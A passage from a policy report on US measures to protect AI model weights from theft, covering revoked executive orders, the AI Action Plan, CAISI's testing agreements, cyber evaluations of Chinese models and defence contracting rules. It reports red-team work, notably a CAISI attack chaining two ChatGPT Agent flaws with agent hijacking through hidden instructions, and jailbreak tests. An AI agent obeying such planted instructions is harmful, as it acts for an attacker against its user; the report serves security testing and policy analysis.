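Because the clause covered weights developed at the site, it might have still applied to copies the company later moved elsewhere. The order did not settle this, so the lawyers drafting the leases would have had to. Either way, the lease would have covered weights in the United States, which the export rule did not.

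Companies that owned or operated the data centres would have had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. It was to provide for joint research and for evaluations of whether the models at the site posed national security risks. Developers would also have had to work with the government on regular assessments of their models' implications for national security, and to offer the models for official use on terms at least as good as market rates. The tests would have been a condition of the lease, but the lease terms set no pass mark and gave officials no right to stop a release after a bad result.

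Companies also had to report who financed the data centre and the models running in it, and limit the role of any investor whom the Secretary of Defense or Energy considered a security risk. The Defense Department had a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites. These were to include penalties for violations and set requirements at the same high FedRAMP level that BIS had chosen for data centres abroad. The Energy Department was to apply essentially the same requirements to its own sites as far as the law allowed.

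These terms would have bound only companies that wanted federal land, not developers that built on private land or rented space from a cloud provider. The two departments also had some room to leave terms out, since the order told them to impose terms only where their legal powers and the national interest allowed. The effect of the terms would have depended on how much companies wanted the land. Land with good access to power was valuable to them in 2025, so some leading developers might have accepted the terms, but a company that disliked them could have built elsewhere.

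### The second revocation

The departments were supposed to have their leasing frameworks ready by 30 June 2025. No developer appears to have signed a lease on these terms before Trump revoked the order on 23 July, the day his administration published its AI Action Plan. He revoked it in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

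The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order would have burdened data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The order did include climate requirements, as developers would have had to secure enough new clean power to match their data centres' electricity use hour by hour. But the clean-power terms and the security terms were separate items in the same list, so Trump could have removed the clean-power terms and kept the security terms. The stated reason does not show whether his advisers objected to the security terms.

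Trump's order kept the use of federal land but dropped most of the conditions. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites for large data centres and the Defense Department to lease suitable land on military bases. It also provides for loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects, including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and projects with at least $500 million of committed investment.

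The only condition resembling the old security terms is that leases on military bases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping a base's people, equipment and buildings safe. A base commander could use the clause to keep a tenant's contractors away from an airfield, but it probably does not extend to setting standards for the tenant's model weights. The order does not mention weights, model testing or the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed CAISI the month before.

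The Defense and Energy Departments can still negotiate security terms in individual leases, because their power to lease land comes from statutes that neither president changed. But after July 2025 an order no longer required them to, and a developer bidding for a site could reasonably question terms that the White House had just revoked.

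## What the AI Action Plan says about protecting AI developers

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, on the same day he revoked the security terms for federal land. The plan lists recommended tasks for federal agencies in three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Only one task deals directly with the theft of AI developers' technology, and it is for agencies to work with the developers.

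### Recommendations to agencies

Three of the president's advisers signed the plan: Michael Kratsios for science and technology, David Sacks for AI, and Marco Rubio for national security. They called its contents "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". Each passage describes a problem and lists actions to address it, usually with the agency that should lead. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, counts 103 actions in its review, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

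None of these actions binds a private company by itself. An agency still needs statutory authority to impose requirements on AI developers, and it usually has to write a rule, as BIS did for its export licence. The security actions also have no deadlines.

The plan gives a reason for revoking Biden's 2023 order that was not in Trump's January orders. The White House wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On this account, it objected less to the reports that developers sent to the Commerce Department than to the regulation that might have followed. The worry had some basis, since BIS had said it wanted the reports partly to judge whether the government needed to act on security.

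### The single action on theft

The advisers named three principles for the whole plan. The first two concern American workers and freedom from ideological bias. The third is that the government must keep advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors", which will take "constant vigilance".

The AI Action Plan applies this principle on page 12, under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". It recommends that the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to enable companies to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats.

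The companies would therefore handle security themselves, with help from the government. The White House did not define a "leading" developer or say what help the government would give. It also set no target level of protection, so almost any joint activity, from a briefing to a shared research programme, would fulfil the recommendation.

The plan's action on protecting AI developers does not mention model weights. The word "weights" appears only in the plan's passage on open models, which discusses academic researchers' need for access to them. The action's broader term, "AI innovations", has the advantage of also covering algorithms and know-how, which the January 2025 licence for weights did not. But the action does not indicate which of these officials and companies should protect first. The voluntary pledges of 2023 did name unreleased weights and some ways of protecting them.

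### Support for open weights

The White House was much more specific about models that developers give away. It wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values", and argued that startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data benefit from models they can run themselves. It recommended making it easier to buy large amounts of computing power for short periods, expanding a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing and models, and encouraging small businesses to use open models. Developers would still decide whether to publish their models.

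Supporting open models is compatible with wanting to prevent theft, because developers who publish their weights choose to give up control of them, and theft takes away that choice. By the logic of BIS's January 2025 rule, stronger open models would leave fewer closed models worth stealing, so the need for protection would be concentrated on the few most advanced ones. The plan contains no extra protection for them.

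### Strict security for the government's own data

The White House set its highest security goal for data centres that military and intelligence agencies use, because it expects AI to process some of the government's most sensitive data. These data centres must withstand attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's definition of SL5, which RAND had judged a year earlier to be impossible to reach. The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and that agencies make more use of classified computing.

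A frontier model running in such a building would be well protected there. But the developer would normally keep other copies in the commercial data centres that serve its customers, and a thief needs only one copy. The new standards would help protect those copies only if commercial operators chose to follow them.

The White House recommended keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure in general, including the power and telecommunications systems that data centres depend on. This could stop intruders from entering a developer's network through hidden access in foreign equipment. The recommendation does not cover vetting staff or limiting outgoing data, although BIS had written conditions on both for data centres abroad six months earlier.

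The plan also includes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in several American industries use such centres to warn one another about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the centre was to share information about threats across critical infrastructure such as power and banking. AI developers would presumably have contributed to it, but the government does not treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector of its own. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that urges the government to make AI such a sector and to put CISA, a part of Homeland Security, in charge of protecting models and data centres. The designation would give developers access to federal services and tools.

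The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", looking for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. The White House argued that American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries "will possess in the near future". It evidently did not expect the American lead to keep dangerous abilities from rivals for long. Theft is one way the lead could end, and officials could learn from the tests what to prepare for if it did.

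### Where the White House chose compulsion

The plan is often described as deregulatory, but the White House was willing to use legal force on other subjects.

| Subject | Whom the measure would bind | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Institutions that receive federal research money | A funding condition with enforcement |
| Equipment for making chips | Exporters | New export controls |
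| Ideological bias in language models | Developers that sell to the government | Procurement rules |
| Theft from AI developers | Nobody | Collaboration |

The plan's passage on DNA offers the sharpest comparison. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. Suppliers can reduce this risk by checking the requested sequences and the customer's identity. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that do both, and wanted this rule enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Its advisers therefore understood the weakness of letting organisations vouch for themselves, and judged this danger serious enough to justify enforcement.

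The White House wrote that the country "must impose strong export controls on sensitive technologies". It recommended new controls on components of chip-making machines and asked agencies to explore ways to check that advanced chips have not reached countries of concern. Allies that undercut American controls could face tariffs. All the specific export proposals concern hardware, and the plan has no replacement for 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS had stopped enforcing two months before. The White House wanted to use the law to keep rivals from training their own frontier models, but relied on cooperation to prevent the theft of existing ones.

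As the procurement rule shows, the government could also use its purchasing to influence AI developers. The White House wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The same contracts could have required suppliers to secure their model weights to a level such as SL3. Several leading developers wanted federal customers, so a security clause would have applied to them without a new statute.

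The White House did not explain why it treated theft differently. The best reason may be that the incentives differ. A DNA supplier that skips a check saves money and will probably never suffer for it, whereas an AI company whose weights are stolen loses a very expensive asset. Relying more on voluntary action is reasonable when a company is protecting its own property. But the company does not bear all the harm from a theft. If a foreign state uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the developer's lost revenue is a small part of the damage, so the developer may spend less on security than the public would want.

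A second possible reason is that the standards were unsettled. Officials could describe a proper check on a DNA order, but even RAND's experts had disagreed about what would stop a capable state from taking weights. Yet BIS had written conditions for data centres abroad, and officials could have started with the cheap measures that experts did agree on. The simplest explanation is political. The administration saw speed in AI development as the main goal, and a security mandate would have looked like the regulation it had just repealed.

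One recommendation could still lead to binding security terms for model weights. The White House asked the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for exporting complete AI packages, from chips to models and applications. Agencies would then help with deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". A developer hosting its model in a foreign data centre under such a deal might have to secure the weights as a condition of federal support. Commerce had received 78 applications by 27 August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, but had not publicly named any packages it would support.

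### The data-centre standards by late 2026

The Wilson Center looked for public evidence on all 103 actions as of the same date. It judged seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine under way, and could not verify the other 33. For security work, the unverified actions are hard to interpret because an agency that briefs a company about foreign hackers has good reason not to publicize the briefing.

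The most substantial public document is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST and CAISI published on 27 July 2026, a year after the plan. Comments were due by 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and lists the threats that those guidelines miss. It concludes that AI data centres still lack established standards and that the analysis should lay the groundwork for them. The draft is better described as preparation for the standards the plan calls for, although an alert from the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes it as implementing that call.

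Unlike the plan, the draft explicitly addresses model weights. It describes model theft as a major threat and calls for operators to categorise and protect weights according to their sensitivity. It includes AI agents as well as employees among insiders, since agents also act with access that the operator has granted them. In shared data centres, the developer wants to keep its weights from the operator and other customers, while the operator has to worry about malicious code from any customer. One suggested remedy is confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so that the operator cannot read it.

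The recommendations are general. For example, Guo and Tomlinson write that some high-security data centres "can" limit the rate of outgoing data at their gateways, whereas BIS's abandoned export rule would have required such a limit on every connection with access to the weights. The draft leaves the security of the building, its perimeter, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. NIST had started discussing some of these topics. Its agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a session on construction and physical security, including a talk on adapting the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms to frontier AI data centres.

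Private companies may use or ignore the draft. It also does not automatically apply to the buildings the White House had in mind, because NIST guidelines cover national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. On the related goal of classified computing, the Wilson Center reports that the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons has opened its first cloud service cleared for secret data.

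### The information-sharing centre

The AI-ISAC had made little visible progress. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described its status at an industry event in early February as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he also said there that he wanted to "get that relationship right". The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched by late 2026.

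*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 2 July that CISA had taken over part of the job by setting up a wider forum for infrastructure companies. The forum's charter lacks the legal protections of an earlier council, which let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The lack of protection would matter to AI developers too, because admitting a weakness in front of competitors and officials is risky.

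Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). In mid-July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about such flaws (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). These efforts should help banks and hospitals fix their software before attackers exploit it, but they protect AI developers only to the extent that developers run the same software.

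On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA, which was supposed to be building the AI-ISAC, had no visible role in it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A month later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was still missing and quoted experts who thought its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get banks and energy companies to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

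### The collaboration on theft

The action on page 12 led to two public documents, both in 2026. The first is a memo from Kratsios on 23 April about distillation, which means copying a model's abilities through its answers. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of doing this on an industrial scale (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). The administration promised to tell companies more about such campaigns, help them coordinate and work with them on defences (Defense One, 2026). None of these measures would require a company to store its weights securely.

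The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further. Trump signed it on 5 June, mainly to get AI into military and intelligence work faster. Section 4(c) gives the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

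The memorandum lists the kinds of help that companies might get:

- threat intelligence, and joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

This addresses theft much better than the plan's one sentence does. Several items, such as help with vetting staff, match needs that RAND and the SL5 Task Force had identified. The government also has information about foreign intelligence services that no company could legally gather.

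However, a developer that has poor security and does not want officials to see it can decline the offer, and the memorandum sets no minimum standard for those that take part. CAISI and Homeland Security, which the 2025 plan had named for this work, are not among the agencies responsible for the partnerships.

The same memorandum is stricter about the government's own systems. It requires agencies to protect the AI they use and to write baseline security practices for it. They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter a system on which the armed forces depend. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Officials were thus prepared to impose duties on AI suppliers to keep them from cutting off the military, but offered them help with preventing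 the theft of weights from their own servers.

The 120-day period ended on 3 October. The White House has not announced any partnerships under section 4(c), and the roadmap for high-security computing, due by early September under the memorandum, has not appeared publicly. Both may exist in classified form. Until a company or an agency describes one, outsiders cannot tell whether the collaboration has improved any developer's protection of its weights.

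The plan's compulsory measures had not made much more progress. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide system for enforcing checks on DNA orders. Rules from 2024 still relied on suppliers attesting that they followed the required practices, a method the White House had wanted to replace. The administration also had not made major changes to the Biden-era controls on chip-making equipment.

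In June 2026, however, the government used export law to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security had "veered" from the 2025 plan. The restriction addressed misuse by people with access to the model and set no standard for how Anthropic should guard the weights.

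## CAISI and its testing agreements

Under the Action Plan, several agencies were to work with AI developers, and CAISI had made more progress than most. It already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden administration, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements give officials access to models before release, but do much less to prevent those models from being stolen.

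### The old institute's powers

After Biden's 2023 order, NIST set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, write guidance and do research. "We're not a regulatory organization," its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said at a Washington think tank in July 2024 (CSIS transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She agreed with her interviewer's suggestion that the institute identified best practices without telling companies what they must do.

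Kelly thought companies would cooperate because they had "a real incentive to get this right", since an accident could put customers off AI. She saw a role for government testers because defence and intelligence agencies know things about cyberattacks that companies do not, and because each laboratory was developing its own standards. The institute ran a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations that helped with its guidance. The Trump administration later made a similar case for voluntary testing.

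The institute never had the power to compel anyone. The mandatory survey of January 2024 came from BIS, a different part of the Commerce Department. The closest the institute came to compulsion was a memorandum that Biden's short-lived order on federal land would have required data-centre companies to sign.

### The new mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute's main guidance for developers was still a draft that nobody had to follow. At a gala that evening, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for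 AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he described CAISI as "a place where people voluntarily go", though working with the old institute had also been voluntary.

The real changes are in the list of tasks:

| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | A range of safety risks, before and after release | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
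| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Guidance | Best practices for testing models and preventing misuse | Best practices for the security of AI systems, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Research | The science of AI safety | Joint research on using and securing commercial AI |
| AI-generated images, audio and video | Guidance on the best techniques for dealing with them | Not on the list |
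| Foreign models | Not a separate task | Assessing their abilities, spread, hidden backdoors and political influence |
| Work abroad | Coordinating safety work with allies | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology |

Lutnick kept most of the testing work and left the centre inside NIST. He dropped safety as the stated purpose and ended the work on AI-generated content, and he added competition with China. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes him as saying that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

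Lutnick's list does not include model weights. The closest item is an instruction to develop guidelines that "measure and improve the security of AI systems", which could cover protecting weights but does not require CAISI to work on that.

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still tests advanced models.

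### How a testing agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to that announcement, after the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated its existing partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. NIST has described the agreements only in outline, so their exact terms are unclear, but its announcements and OpenAI's own account show roughly how the work is done.

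Testing begins when a company gives the testers access to a model. Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute was to receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The 2026 agreements also cover both stages. Developers frequently supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to write attack code can look harmless even if it is very good at writing it. Testing these versions also shows roughly what a thief could do with the weights.

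In 2025 OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute deeper access, which included unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the institute could keep testing.

The testers then measure what the model can do, especially in the areas of national security risk that Lutnick named. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

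The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments, although Lutnick had mentioned only unclassified evaluations in his statement. Classified testing would let experts compare a model's answers with secret information that they could never put into a public test. NIST did not explain where the model runs during these tests. If a developer has to place a copy on a government network, the weights must be protected there too.

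The company and the officials involved see the test results, and the public learns only what one of them publishes. NIST did not name the models in the 40 evaluations. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House has since asked both companies to have new models reviewed in the United States before British testers see them. The reason given was "because they're American companies".

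If a model does badly in testing, CAISI can tell the developer and other officials. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a pass mark or a power to delay a release. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer may fix the problem, restrict who can use the model, or release it anyway. The government would have to use another power to stop the release, such as the export law it used on an Anthropic model in June 2026.

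The memoranda are not binding, so a company can leave by no longer handing over its models. It would lose free testing by people with access to intelligence about real attackers, and it might have to explain its decision to customers and the White House. These are real deterrents, and no signatory appears to have left. But because companies can leave, CAISI has to remain useful and agreeable to those it tests, which a mandatory inspector would not have to do.

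### What CAISI found out about Chinese models

CAISI has published the most about models from China, which the Action Plan told it to study. Its first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick called the results proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's findings are harder to trust when its own department is promoting one side of the comparison, though the figures are specific enough for others to check.

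The evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more useful for judging the danger of theft. CAISI and the British institute published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out and a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn a flaw it is told about into a working attack, in stages ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models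 reached it on an average of 20.

For the other test, the evaluators built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete the attack by itself.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
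| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The evaluators acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders, that models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and that the builders had deliberately left a path through the network. They also based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, which makes it less certain than other models' scores. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the American closed-weight models to measure their full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

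These numbers give a rough idea of what a thief would gain over someone who downloads an open model. In July 2026, the gain was taking full control through a browser flaw about half the time instead of never. In spring 2026, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). A stolen model would therefore be useful to a hostile state mainly for those months.

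### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best documented success with an American company concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and browse the web for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI's testers understand how the system was built, and that CAISI worked with OpenAI in July 2025 to look for weaknesses. The testers found two new flaws in the released product. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

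At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

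This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the partnership well. But the company had little apparent reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product, and Britain's AI Security Institute confirms that both institutes helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses. The case shows that a non-binding agreement can improve security quickly when the problem is specific and the company wants to fix it.

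Weights are harder to protect this way. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent put customers' accounts at risk, not OpenAI's weights, and a few engineers could repair them in a day. Better protection against state hackers may require new buildings, vetted staff and slower work for researchers. A company can agree with every finding and still postpone these changes.

### Unfinished advice on theft

The old institute included advice on theft in NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Managing the risk of model theft was among the objectives in the first draft, from July 2024, according to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. NIST published a second draft on 15 January 2025 after comments from more than 70 experts. BIS, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, published its export rule the same day. That rule set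 binding security conditions for weights abroad, while NIST's advice for weights at home was optional.

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) changed the objective to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". It says "if necessary" because NIST wanted the guidelines to also suit developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights.

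The draft recommends that a developer first estimate how much harm could result if someone obtained the model. The developer should consider who might try to steal it, how skilled they are, whether an employee might help them, and how well the company follows existing standards such as NIST's control catalogue. The developer can also hire testers to attempt a break-in.

The developer should then match its protection to the risk. NIST suggests guarding against the removal of large amounts of data, restricting which employees can reach the weights, and using two-party control, so that no one can reach them alone. RAND's list includes similar measures. Cloud companies that hold weights for a developer should take comparable steps.

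NIST's most demanding advice concerns models that are safe only as long as nobody steals them. It recommends developing such a model only when the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If the developer learns that the risk has grown, it should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. The export rule, by contrast, set no conditions on domestic training.

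The guidelines were only advice. NIST let organisations meet each objective in whatever way they considered appropriate and gave no test for when the risk of theft was low enough. An AI company could have read the passage on halting development, decided that its own risk was acceptable, and still have followed the guidelines.

The draft was based partly on Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked five days after NIST published the draft. The comment period continued until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by late 2026. The draft remains available and developers can still follow it, but no official is asking companies whether they do.

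### No public test of how developers guard weights

CAISI has since turned to other topics, and the publications that NIST lists up to mid-2026 cover model evaluations, measurement methods and AI agents. The nearest thing to new guidance on weights is the draft analysis of data-centre security from July 2026.

CAISI has not published an audit of any developer's defences, and none of its public evaluations examines how a company stores its weights. The agreements give it access to models and products, which is different from access to a company's internal network. It may have examined companies' defences or weight storage privately or in classified work, but neither NIST nor any company has mentioned it.

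CAISI could test how well a company protects its model weights if the company extended its agreement to include an attempted theft. Lutnick's mandate allows work on the security of AI systems, and the team that broke into ChatGPT Agent had the combination of ordinary hacking skills and AI knowledge that such a test would need. The testers could measure a company's defenses against RAND's security levels, but they would need staff able to imitate a professional criminal gang for SL3 and an intelligence service for SL4.

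Companies have reason to refuse such a test, since the results would show attackers how to break in and the companies would have to trust CAISI to keep the findings safe. A company might also fear that officials would use a bad result to justify regulation. A confidential test with no penalty would ease some of these fears, and the ChatGPT Agent case suggests that it could work. Under the voluntary system, government testers have so far examined the companies' models but, as far as outsiders can tell, not the security of the places where the weights are kept.

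### Money, directors and the White House

CAISI would struggle to take on much more. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no staff count. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

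The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns and dismissed him within days. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July without a public explanation. In his three months as director, Fall had announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

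The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the centre's work. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both details to the news site The Information, which quoted a White House official blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

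People disagree about whether this is good for testing. Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the AI industry. Both could be right. The centre has no power of its own, so it needs someone powerful to take its results seriously, but a company that disliked a result could then lobby that person.

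Outsiders have less and less information for judging the government's testing of AI models. ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely some AI systems performed. The Kimi K3 assessment, from late July, may be among the last of these reports. The White House has also not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, the June 2026 executive order had given other agencies the lead on the models with the most dangerous hacking abilities.

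CAISI has little protection against changes like these because the executive branch created it without a statute. In 2024 senators proposed writing the AI Safety Institute into law through the Future of AI Innovation Act, but the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Lutnick was therefore able to change the centre's name and purpose with an announcement, and a later secretary could close it or drop its agreements in the same way.

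## Binding duties from Congress and the states

Trump could withdraw Biden's orders on his own, but only Congress can repeal a federal statute, and the president cannot repeal state laws. Since late 2025, Congress and three states have passed laws that concern how AI developers protect model weights. As of early December 2026, only California's law was already binding on developers. It requires them to describe their security but does not set a minimum standard.

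### Contract terms in the 2026 defence act

Congress's annual defence authorisation act sets policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, five months after the AI Action Plan. Section 1513 guards against theft through purchasing rules, which the plan had proposed using against ideological bias in models.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover "the unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems or data". Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". Congress listed model weights, source code, training data and the details of algorithms among the things to protect.

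Congress wanted priority given to the most capable AI systems. The strictest requirements on contractors for those systems must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for networks used for intelligence, military command and weapons. That is probably a stricter standard than FedRAMP High, the level BIS chose for its abandoned export rule. The Secretary decides which systems must meet this standard.

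Such a framework would bind a company only after several steps. The Pentagon has to write the standards, building on NIST's guidelines and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the programme through which contractors show they meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. It must then amend its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or "take other similar action". Contracting officers can then put the new clause into contracts, and a company must follow the security measures once it signs. A company that lied about its security could face a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

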